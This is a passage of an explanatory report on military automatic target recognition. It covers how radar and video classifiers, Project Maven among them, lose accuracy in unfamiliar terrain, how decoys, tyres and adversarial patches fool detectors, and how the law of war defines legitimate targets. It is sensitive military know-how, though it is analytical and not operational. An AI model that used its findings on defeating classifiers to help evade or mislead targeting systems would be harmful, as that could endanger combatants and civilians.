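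These results hold for a small number of training chips. Shaya chose 230 because the scarcest combination of vehicle type and angle had only 236, and accepts that extra angles might help if each came with much more data. The experiment used a single network design, and the collection's angles are 15 degrees apart, so the effect of a five-degree gap is unknown. The test chips came from the same scenes as the training chips and included the ground, so some of the lost accuracy may come from familiar ground that looks different at a new angle. The experiment varies only the angle, but an army would usually meet a new angle and a new place together.

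In a further experiment, Shaya trained networks on images at 15 and 45 degrees, but included only 15-degree images for ten of the 40 vehicle types. Accuracy on those ten types at 45 degrees was 28.7 per cent, down from 41.0 per cent when no type had 45-degree training images. Adding 45-degree images of the other 30 types had therefore made the networks worse at recognising these ten. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to treat the look of a 45-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30, which was always true in training but false for a quarter of the types in the test.

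### From simulated radar images to measured ones

An army cannot collect radar images of its opponent's tanks from every angle, so engineers compute images from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. The labels are then perfectly reliable, but the images differ from real ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences to inaccurate models, approximations in the physics and backgrounds that are too uniform.

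SAMPLE, a dataset the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, is the usual test of whether this matters. It pairs real radar images of ten vehicles with simulated versions of the same views. Networks trained on the simulated images at first did badly on the real ones. *Matching Component Analysis for Transfer Learning* (2019) cites accuracies of 24 per cent for a small network and 55 per cent for a larger one. In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95 per cent by combining several standard training techniques, such as adding random noise and averaging the outputs of several networks.

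Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, objected that SAMPLE made the task unrealistically easy. Its creators had modelled the exact vehicles that the radar had recorded, using photographs and notes to match the details of each one. They had also shifted the real images to line up each vehicle with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing which vehicle it is. Camus and colleagues instead used ready-made models from the internet, which contained mistakes. Their bulldozer had its blade raised, although the real bulldozer's blade rested on the ground, and one of their tanks had the wrong turret shape.

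The combination of tricks that had scored 91 per cent on SAMPLE scored 20 per cent with these models. Randomly shifting the training images, so that the vehicle's exact position mattered less, raised that to only 31. Adversarial training held up best, scoring 77 per cent on SAMPLE and 54 here. It alters each training image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error. Every training run converged normally, so the engineers would have had no warning before the test on real images. When Camus, Houssay and colleagues also made SAMPLE itself a little harder, by undoing the alignment and adding variants of two vehicles, the 95 per cent fell to 66 (*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, 2025).

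Results have improved a lot since. In 2022 the team reached 75 per cent by combining adversarial training with random changes to the sharpness, noise and background of the simulated images. In its 2025 work, it compared two simulators on the same vehicle models. One searches the model for standard reflecting shapes, such as flat plates and right-angled corners, and the other traces rays as they bounce. Networks trained on images from the first scored 80.6 per cent on real MSTAR images, those trained on the second scored 86.4, and those trained on both scored 87.9. The networks still mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, which are similar in size and shape.

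The 88 per cent is in one way better evidence than the 99 per cent that networks score after training on MSTAR itself, because the simulated images contained none of MSTAR's grass for the networks to memorise. But the team has been testing on MSTAR for years, and its methods may have come to suit that collection. The team also reports similar results on a second set of real images, with other targets and another radar, which it had never seen while building the system. That is a much stronger check, although the paper gives no figures for it.

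Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time, which the comparison of ATRNet-STAR scenes could not do. Part of a radar pulse bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns. These echoes appear among the vehicle's own bright points in the image, so a black mask over the surroundings can't remove them. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated the MSTAR vehicles on different kinds of ground, trained networks on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. The networks scored 77.9 per cent when the simulation left out these echoes, 79.4 per cent when it assumed perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent when it used rough ground, depending on the shape of the bumps.

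A second test used simulated images for both training and testing. Testing a network on ground with a different roughness from its training ground lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points on average. Place therefore affects how a vehicle looks to a radar, but this drop is small compared with the 74 points in Shaya's change of scene. The simulated ground was bare, with no trees or walls to cast shadows on the vehicle or add their own echoes.

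Satellite photographs have a related problem even when every image is real. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested image-sharpening models on pairs of pictures showing the same places, taken by two satellite systems, Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope. Models trained on artificially blurred images scored poorly on these real pairs by the usual measures. Training on real pairs narrowed the gap but did not close it, and it added false detail that made the sharpened images unusable for a later task. Because the study tested sharpening rather than recognition, it doesn't estimate how many vehicles a classifier would misidentify, but it suggests that a recogniser that works on one satellite's pictures needs a new test on another's.

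### Maven away from its training footage

In December 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who oversaw Project Maven, described its first deployment. The team had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of old drone video from the Middle East, but the deployment site looked different. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Shanahan gave examples: "there's more scrub brush or there's fewer buildings or there's animals running around". More scrub changes how the images look, fewer buildings change the proportion of objects in each class, and the algorithms may have had no label for the animals.

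The software was about 60 per cent accurate after a few days, and needed six updates in about eight days to reach the 80 per cent accuracy of its first trial. This is good evidence that footage from the new place helps, though the figures come from the people running the project.

Katrina Manson's book on Maven gives a less flattering account. In a review of it, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. Manson gave one reason in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*: the software examined each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off as it repeatedly found and lost an object. A member of the project then worked alongside the operators, and the algorithms became somewhat useful. During one raid, the algorithms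 picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of their detections were wrong.

Government Executive placed the first trial in the Middle East, so the two accounts may describe different sites. Both accounts could also be true of the same site. If the software correctly identified 80 of 100 real objects and also drew boxes around 100 patches of scrub, it would have found 80 per cent of the objects, but 56 per cent of its boxes would be wrong. Neither account defines its percentage precisely enough to tell whether they conflict.

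When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's software was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, as Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", its name for possible targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Those numbers show that soldiers found the system useful, but they don't measure how often the algorithms were right, because people and other sources of intelligence also helped to choose the points.

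The best-known accuracy figures came from Bloomberg in 2024. As York (2024) reports them in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven closer to 60 per cent, but Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60 and 84 per cent, but for objects in general. It adds that the training data came mostly from deserts and that Maven did worse elsewhere.

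Maven's accuracy halved in snow, as one would expect from a system trained mostly on images of sand. But neither account gives the number of images in the test or the soldiers' accuracy in snow. Snow covers tracks and softens outlines, so people probably do worse too. Without the soldiers' score, nobody can tell how much of Maven's drop came from unfamiliar images and how much from images that are hard for everyone.

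These figures are more than two years old, and the software has changed. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven platform had improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gave no figures for recognition accuracy. Manson's reporting suggests that some of the old difficulties remain at sea. The Pentagon fed algorithms a huge collection of images of Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make them lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. This was also because the software was late and difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

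### What more varied training fixes

Larger and more varied training sets often transfer better. Some of the best evidence comes from Camus and colleagues, who also measured the losses. They found in 2026 that a network trained on all nine kinds of rough ground together scored 86.5 per cent on real MSTAR images. This matched the best result from any single kind, without engineers having to guess in advance which kind would suit. On the simulated tests, the network avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss caused by a change of ground. It was trained on no more images per round than the other networks, so the gain came from variety, not quantity.

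This seems to conflict with Shaya's finding that extra angles did not help. The reason may be that adding other angles in Shaya's experiment meant giving up images from a useful one. Camus and colleagues could avoid that trade-off and show every vehicle from every angle on every kind of ground, because their simulator produced 648,000 images in under four hours on one graphics card.

*CrossEarth-SAR* (2026) describes a radar model with on the order of a billion adjustable values, trained on 200,000 images from many sources. The paper reports that it transferred better than earlier models on 22 benchmarks covering eight kinds of change between training and use. But the model's task is to assign each pixel to a category, and doing that well doesn't show that it could tell two tanks apart in an unfamiliar city. SARATR-X, whose task is closer to telling tanks apart, trained on nearly as many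 radar images and still did badly in Shaya's new scenes.

Varied training images also protect only against the variations that somebody has included. The simulated test used the same nine kinds of ground as the training images, with the bumps in new places, so it doesn't show how accurate the system would be on a tenth kind. Each further factor multiplies the number of images. Ten turret positions would turn 648,000 images into almost 6.5 million, even without trees, damage or snow. Simulators make it practical to produce that many images, as long as the engineers know what to simulate. The Maven team, for example, could have added scrub and goats to its training footage if it had thought of them.

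Training on a wider range of images does not show how common tanks are in the next district, so somebody still has to supply or estimate that. It also does not help when the correct label for an object changes, because the added images still carry labels from before the change.

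## Decoys, disguise and images altered to fool the classifier

An enemy can add to the accidental errors caused by snow and scrub by finding out which images a classifier gets wrong and deliberately producing more like them. The classifier's test score then stops predicting its performance, even if the weather and terrain match the training images exactly.

Suppose tank crews have 100 common ways of parking and covering their vehicles, and a classifier recognises the tank in 97 of them. If the crews choose at random, the classifier finds 97 per cent of the tanks, but it finds none if their commander discovers one of the three arrangements it misses and orders every crew to use that one.

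### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training brings down the average loss over the images that somebody happened to collect. Against an opponent, what matters is the worst-case loss:

W(θ) = (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(a(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ), taking the maximum over every a in A

Here A is the set of changes the opponent can make without altering the correct label, and a(xᵢ) is image i after one of those changes. For each image, the formula counts only the change that produces the highest loss. In the example, the average loss is low because 97 arrangements cause no trouble, and the worst-case loss is high because of the other three.

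A worst-case figure means little until someone specifies A, the set of changes an enemy can make. If A includes hiding the tank in a barn, every classifier fails completely and the figure can't help anyone choose between them. Limiting A to alterations that fit on the tank's roof makes the comparison useful.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, added the simulated echoes of four metal reflectors to MSTAR radar images. Randomly arranged reflectors fooled the A-ConvNet classifier 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for arrangements that a computer search had picked to cause errors. An army that tested only random arrangements would have wrongly concluded that its classifier was fairly safe.

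Even a search gives only a minimum estimate of how bad the worst case is. When Lemeire and colleagues gave four search methods the same number of attempts, success rates ranged from 35 to 64 per cent, so a defender who had tried only the weakest method would have underestimated the danger by almost half.

### Decoys, disguises and adversarial patterns

A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, looks like a target but lacks its function. Disguise hides the appearance of a real target, as when a crew covers a gun with a net or puts a warhead in a fishing boat. An adversarial pattern changes the classifier's output, but people can still recognise the object. For example, a detector may miss a car in a photograph because of a patterned sheet on its roof.

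A good enough decoy defeats even a perfect image classifier. Suppose a district holds 10 tanks and 30 decoys, and the decoys produce exactly the same images as the tanks, equally often. For any such image x,

P(tank | x) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25

If 10 of 40 objects are tanks and the other 30 are decoys that look the same in images, the best a classifier can do is give each object a 0.25 probability of being a tank. The army can attack all of them and waste 30 munitions, or attack none and spare 10 tanks. More training images would not help. Different information might, such as heat from an engine or tracks leading to the vehicle, until the enemy builds decoys that imitate those too.

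An image with an adversarial pattern still contains enough information to identify the object, because people can recognise it. A better classifier could therefore get it right. The error reveals a fault in the features the network has learned, much as the blackout tests revealed its use of the grass.

A disguise can fool a classifier because the image lacks the information needed to identify the target, as when a boat carrying explosives looks exactly like a fishing boat. But if the disguise is poor and people see through it, the classifier is at fault.

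### Decoys in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. People chose the targets, so the campaign shows how decoys work on pilots and analysts, not on automatic target recognition (ATR). In an account published by NDU Press (2019), a US pilot recalls that decoys multiplied as the war went on, drawing both attention and bombs. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* reported that fake guns and painted roads had fooled NATO. Its reporter drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas and saw four damaged army trucks, two abandoned lorries and one destroyed military jeep, but no wrecked tanks.

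General Henry Shelton, the most senior US officer, had said that NATO destroyed about 120 tanks. In July 1999, a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations to check. The Independent reported what NATO concluded about 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

| NATO's finding | Claimed strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
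| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

In May 2000, Newsweek published much lower figures from an internal US Air Force document. The document listed 14 tanks verifiably destroyed, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. It listed 58 accurate strikes of all kinds, compared with the 744 that NATO had confirmed, according to Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*. Newsweek said the Air Force had suppressed the document. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* says it was a working draft from August 1999, and quotes Brigadier General John Corley, who headed the assessment, denying that anyone had suppressed a report.

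Much of this dispute is about what counts as proof. Newsweek's 14 tanks may be consistent with NATO's 26 vehicles, since the 26 can include self-propelled guns. The main disagreement is over the other 67 that NATO accepted without finding a wreck. NATO argued that Serbian forces could easily have towed damaged vehicles away. That is plausible, so a missing wreck doesn't prove the pilot hit a decoy.

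The recount therefore leaves the success of the decoys very uncertain. Without the duplicates there were 162 strikes. Decoys took about 6 per cent of them if none of the 60 unconfirmed strikes hit a decoy, and 43 per cent if all of them did. Even that range assumes that NATO was right about the 67. An engineer who had used the pilots' reports as labels would have trained a network to recognise at least nine decoys as armoured vehicles.

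### Iran, Ukraine and the tyres on Russian bombers

Reports from the 2026 war on Iran describe decoys on both sides. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, describe wreckage as the clearest evidence yet that US forces have used the ADM-160, a small air-launched decoy that imitates an aircraft on air-defence radar. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, says in *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) that US strike footage shows attacks on decoys, abandoned boats and empty crates. Footage from the air is poor evidence of whether a crate was empty, and even if the claim is right, it doesn't show whether software or people picked those targets.

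Russia has laid car tyres on its aircraft during the war in Ukraine. A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. Oleniak seems to report in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that Russia also painted fake aircraft and put tyres on those, but the wording is unclear.

SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained why it puts tyres on some of its military aircraft. They might protect the aircraft physically, but TWZ's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* says it is more likely that they were there to confuse the sensors of incoming weapons. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models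 to recognise a plane. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remark as confirmation that the tyres are meant to confuse missile seekers. The remark is good evidence that tyres make planes harder for some classifiers to recognise, but it is weaker evidence of what Russia intended, and it doesn't show that any missile missed.

The tyres hide little in an ordinary photograph. People recognised the bomber in the satellite picture, so if a classifier fails on it, the fault is in the features the classifier uses. In an infrared image, however, the tyres might break up the aircraft's outline and leave any classifier with less information. Russia may have had the same aim when it repainted Black Sea warships with large dark areas. TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests that the paint suppresses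 infrared and was probably meant to confuse the recognition software in Storm Shadow missiles.

Ukraine may have used museum aircraft to train software to recognise Russian bombers. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, its drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia. That day the news outlet Clash Report said Ukraine had trained the software on Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers in a museum in Poltava, according to Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) and the Council on Foreign Relations also mention the museum aircraft, but both attribute the story to unspecified reports, so they don't independently confirm it.

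If the story is true, the software learned to recognise working bombers from images of museum aircraft. It could learn from the labels what a Tu-95 looks like, but not which ones can still fly, so it would presumably pick out a bomber in the museum as readily as one on a Russian runway.

### Adversarial patterns outside the computer

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss. An attacker instead keeps the network fixed and adjusts a pattern to raise the loss (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). This works well in digital tests, where researchers paste the pattern directly into the image. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) found that a fairly small pattern could hide a whole aircraft from a detector in such a test.

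Printed patterns are a harder test. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patterns on or around three cars and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. Hartnett and colleagues fixed patterns to a Jeep in the Californian desert, or laid them along its route, and filmed mostly from about 120 metres. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared computed patterns with random ones of the same size, but only digitally.

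| Test | Method | Computed pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Printed | Detector's confidence fell by 25–80% | No printed test |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Printed | No success in any frame | No printed test |
| Woo and Lee | Digital | Detection score fell from 56% to 4–11% | Fell to 20–40% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Simulated radar | Fooled the network 69% of the time | 7% of the time |

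In Woo and Lee's tests of patterns on a car's roof, a random pattern lowered the detector's score by 36 points, and the computed design lowered it by only another 14. Most of that fall evidently came from covering much of the roof with any pattern, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall in their detector's score mainly to the computed designs. Du and colleagues printed no random patterns, so part of the 25 to 80 per cent they report may have the same cause. The real-world results in Woo and Lee's paper are Du's figures, not a second experiment.

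The effect in Du's test depended heavily on the conditions. On the same white car, a roof pattern cut the detector's confidence by 80 per cent in a shaded street and by 25 per cent in a sunny car park. Strips around the car worked better than a roof pattern in the digital tests but worse when printed.

Distribution shift can defeat an attacker as well as a classifier, and it probably explains much of the difference between Du's partial success and Hartnett's failure. Du and colleagues computed their patterns from pictures of the same street and car park where they used them. Hartnett and colleagues used existing collections of aerial images, then filmed from higher up in a desert with glare and dust. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern by about a tenth removed its effect.

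A more recent test of printed decals is inconclusive. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their designs to colours they had measured on a real printer. They detected no effect from the printed decals, but their test could rule out only success rates above 13.3 per cent. They had predicted 12.1 per cent from simulation, so the decals may have worked as well as expected. Even in simulation, the decals had little effect on detectors, at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control object of the same size.

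Nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on radar when Lemeire and colleagues wrote. Their simulation omits radar shadows and echoes between the reflectors and the vehicle, and they assume that the attacker can place every reflector precisely. The 69.1 per cent also depends on the attacker having the network itself. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) reports average success rates of 26 to 35 per cent, depending on the method, against three target networks. The definition of an adversarial pattern is also less clear for radar, because most people can't read a radar image well enough to recognise the object in the first place.

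Hartnett and colleagues object that armies already have cheap decoys and camouflage, so a computed pattern matters only if it works better than those. None of these experiments shows that it does. Du's results do suggest that an attacker who knows the detector could sometimes hide a vehicle from a low-flying drone, and that knowledge is easy to get when an army uses an open-source detector.

### A fishing boat on the radar

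An attacker can use disguise without knowing anything about the network. According to Reifschneider's *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with drone boats carrying explosives, some of them converted fishing boats with dummies aboard. Reifschneider tested how a port might detect such boats with a shore camera and radar.

Adversarial patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera in up to 29 per cent of digital attempts, but in 420 configurations they never made the classifier label a hostile boat as harmless. Hiding from the camera gains the attacker little if the port also has radar, because a radar track with no matching camera detection can set off an alarm. A disguised boat avoids that alarm because the camera detects it and labels it a fishing boat.

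Reifschneider therefore compared the camera's label with the boat's movements, because an attacker can repaint a hull but still has to get the boat to its target. The test used recorded tracks of harmless vessels, with the last part of each replaced by a simulated attack. Among boats labelled recreational that headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were approaching the port caught 94 to 95 per cent, while a check on speed alone caught 12 per cent. A boat that stays slow enough to pass both checks takes about 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, which gives the defenders time to look at it. A boat that turns towards the port late may leave them about a minute.

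These results come from data that included no real attacks and used ships' broadcast position reports in place of radar tracks. They still show how to get around the limit that a perfect disguise places on an image classifier. The port needs information that isn't in the image and that the attacker can't fake without giving something up.

### When a harmless object looks like a target

Reifschneider's two checks together also flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless approaches by recreational boats. A family hurrying home ahead of a storm may move much like an attacker. An alarm is only a reason to look more closely, but a false alarm is more dangerous if the next step is to fire.

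A classifier can also mistake a civilian lorry for an army lorry because the two look alike. Attacking a decoy wastes a munition, but attacking a civilian lorry may kill its driver. An enemy can study the classifier and adapt, whereas the driver has less influence over the result because he doesn't know which features of a lorry lead the software to put a box around it.

If enemies often pose as civilians, commanders will be tempted to lower the threshold for reporting a target, which catches more disguised attackers but also flags more farmers and fishermen.

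### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits some kinds of deception and forbids others. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of the law of war. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one example. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also forbids killing or wounding by perfidy.

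An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse because it is meant to draw an attack and does not imitate anything the law protects. Tyres placed on a bomber are also a ruse. A navy commits perfidy, which is unlawful, if it fills a boat with explosives, seats dummies dressed as fishermen in it, and kills sailors who held their fire because they took the dummies for real fishermen. The legal test is whether the deception exploits a protection that the law gives and whether the attacker kills, injures or captures someone by means of it, however good or bad the imitation is.

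An adversarial pattern on a tank might make a classifier report an ambulance, although anyone looking at the picture would see a tank. The 1977 treaty refers to the confidence of an adversary, and lawyers could argue over whether an adversary's software can have any, a question the drafters had no reason to consider. If an officer sees only the word "ambulance" on a screen and holds fire, the pattern has deceived a person as well. Reifschneider's patterns never produced a harmless label, so for boats at least this remains hypothetical.

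The ban on perfidy protects real fishermen by forbidding attackers to pose as them. If one in 1,000 boats of a certain appearance carries explosives but looks the same on camera as the rest, port defences that fire on every such boat will attack 999 innocent crews for each attacker they stop.

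## What the law means by a legitimate target, and how much of it an image shows

The law of war protects those 999 crews because they are civilians, and their boats because they are civilian objects. Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. "Legitimate target" usually means a person or thing that an army may attack under these rules. A classifier could learn to recognise legitimate targets from images only if the images showed the facts the rules depend on.

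### Objects

An object is a military objective if it passes two tests in article 52(2). It must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use". Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either test is a civilian object.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 mention military objectives but do not define them, as Dinstein points out in *Legitimate Military Objectives*. A binding definition came only with the 1977 protocol. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Just Security's legal analysis of a US missile strike in Iran, lawyers widely regard this definition as customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the protocol, such as the United States. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* reports that in 2000 a committee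 reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal treated it as the generally accepted definition.

A tank contributes to military action by its nature, because it is built for fighting. A bridge may contribute by its location, if an army's supply route crosses it, and a school contributes by its use while soldiers are quartered in it. An object may also contribute by its purpose, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines in its 2024 report on challenges to the law of war as intended future use. A school might therefore qualify because the enemy has decided to move troops into it next week.

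An object can pass one test and fail the other. An army may bring its supplies over a bridge, but if three other bridges nearby have spare capacity, destroying that one may gain its opponent nothing. Bombing a theatre might frighten a government into peace talks, but the theatre contributes nothing to the fighting, and the ICRC says such political benefits don't count as military advantage.

The phrase "circumstances ruling at the time" means an attacker has to assess the object as it is at the time of the attack. Just Security notes that factories, depots and barracks can change character over months or years, so a classification that was once correct may now be wrong.

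Even a military objective is not always lawful to attack. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That depends on who is nearby and which weapon the attacker chooses, so correctly labelling a picture of a tank as a "military objective" would not establish that firing on it is lawful.

### People

Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants. An enemy may generally attack combatants at any time, including when they are cooking, sleeping or retreating. Nearly everyone else is a civilian, and article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

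Combatants are protected from attack once they are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. Under Article 41, this means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They keep the protection only if they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should have recognised, as out of the fight.

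Two people who look alike can therefore have opposite statuses. A soldier lying still in a trench is a lawful target if he is asleep, but not if a wound has left him unconscious. Article 42 forbids shooting at a pilot who is parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but it does not protect airborne troops descending by parachute.

The treaty does not define direct participation in hostilities. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, sets out the position that the ICRC reached after discussing the question with legal experts from 2003 to 2008. The guidance does not bind states, and it doesn't always reflect what most of the experts thought. Under it, an act has to meet three criteria:

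1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Tapping the enemy command's telephones is enough. Refusing to act as an informer is not.
2. **Direct causation.** The act causes the harm in one step, or forms an integral part of a specific operation that does. A lookout in an ambush meets this criterion, but a worker in an ammunition factory does not.
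3. **Belligerent nexus.** The aim of the act is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. Someone who steals army equipment for private use fails this test, however much the army misses it.

Melzer applies the criteria to a civilian driving a lorry full of ammunition. The driver is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he is delivering it to guns in action at the front, but not if he is taking it from a factory to a port. The lorry is a military objective on both trips, so an attacker may target it on the way to the port, but must then count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. Even a sensor that could detect the shells under the tarpaulin would not reveal the driver's status, because that depends on where he is going.

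The aim of an act can be just as hard to see. Civilians who block a road to help insurgents escape are participating in hostilities, but refugees who hold up an army by crowding the same road are not. A driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection, although he looks the same as a driver who knows.

### Four disputes

It is disputed whether tanker lorries are legitimate targets when their oil pays for an armed group. The United States counts objects that sustain a war economy as military objectives. The argument for this is that an army without money soon runs out of weapons, so destroying its exports can weaken it as much as destroying its guns. States have also attacked such objects for a long time. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Confederate cotton because its sale paid for arms.

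The ICRC replies that the treaty refers to military action and so requires a close connection with the fighting. Almost every farm, bank and taxpayer helps to sustain a country at war, so a rule that covered them all would leave few civilian objects. Supporters of the wider rule can answer that the second test still protects a farm whose loss would make no military difference. The treaty's wording supports the ICRC and the practice of some states supports the American view, so the answer depends largely on how much weight a lawyer gives to each.

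The dispute over dual-use infrastructure is mostly about what counts as a single object. A power station may supply both a hospital and a military headquarters. The ICRC accepts that the station can become a military objective, but says military use alone does not make it one. The attacker has to apply both tests to the particular part it wants to destroy, and may not classify a whole electricity grid in advance. A commander might object that a grid reroutes power around a single broken line, so attacking one part achieves nothing. In counting harm, the ICRC includes foreseeable later effects, such as those of a long power cut on a hospital's patients, and complains that some states leave long-term effects out.

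Melzer treats people as members of an armed group's forces only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians. Melzer argues that a looser test would lead to many people being killed by mistake, because such groups rarely have uniforms or enlistment papers, and people may be connected with them through family, clan or force.

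The United States takes a wider view and allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of the group. The main argument for this is equality, since an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time. Melzer also relies on equality to explain why a group's fighters should not regain protection between battles, which would give them an advantage over soldiers, whom their enemies may attack at any time. Critics would apply the same reasoning to the group's cook. Melzer's side can reply that an army's cook wears a uniform, so attackers are much less likely to shoot somebody else by mistake.

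Lawyers also disagree about how long participation lasts. Suppose a farmer plants a roadside bomb on Monday, works in his fields on Tuesday, and plants another bomb on Wednesday. According to Melzer, participation includes travelling to the attack and back, and ends once he has, for example, hidden his equipment and returned to other activities. The farmer is protected on Tuesday if he acts on his own and only occasionally, but not if he has a continuous combat function in an armed group.

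Critics call this a revolving door, because a civilian can go in and out of protection with each attack. Melzer defends it as an intended part of the law, since even repeated participation in the past doesn't reliably predict what a civilian will do next. In 2006, however, Israel's High Court of Justice held that a civilian who has made a terrorist organisation his "home", and carries out a chain of attacks for it with short rests between them, has no immunity during the rests, because he is using them to prepare for the next attack. But some of the ICRC's experts worried that treating even the journey home from an attack as participation would invite arbitrary killings.

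A photograph taken on Tuesday shows a man ploughing. His legal status depends on what he did on Monday, what role he has in an armed group, and which interpretation of the law is correct.

### What a picture can show

Most cases are less contested than the farmer's, but an image may still not show the facts that decide them. The table covers each of the treaty's grounds and adds surrender.

| Legal question | Example | Can an image show it? | What else the attacker needs to know | How fast it can change |
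|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank | Usually, unless it is a good decoy | Who controls it, and whether it is already a wreck | Rarely changes, but another army can capture the tank within minutes |
| Location | A bridge on a supply route | It shows where the bridge is, but not how much the enemy depends on it | Other crossings, and where the enemy is moving | Hours or days, as the front moves |
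| Purpose | A former barracks, now a school, that the enemy may want back | Hardly ever | The enemy's orders or plans | As soon as a commander changes the plan |
| Use | A school once used as a barracks | Sometimes, if soldiers or pupils are outside | What is happening inside, from recent and repeated observation | Overnight |
| Military advantage | The same bridge | No | The attacker's own plans, and what the enemy would do without the bridge | Minutes, if the plan changes |
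| Surrender | A soldier raising his hands | Often, from close up and at the right moment | Whether he is still fighting or trying to escape | Seconds |

ATR is most useful for judging an object's nature, because a tank's shape usually shows what it is for. The other questions depend much more on what people are doing or planning, and an image may show little of that.

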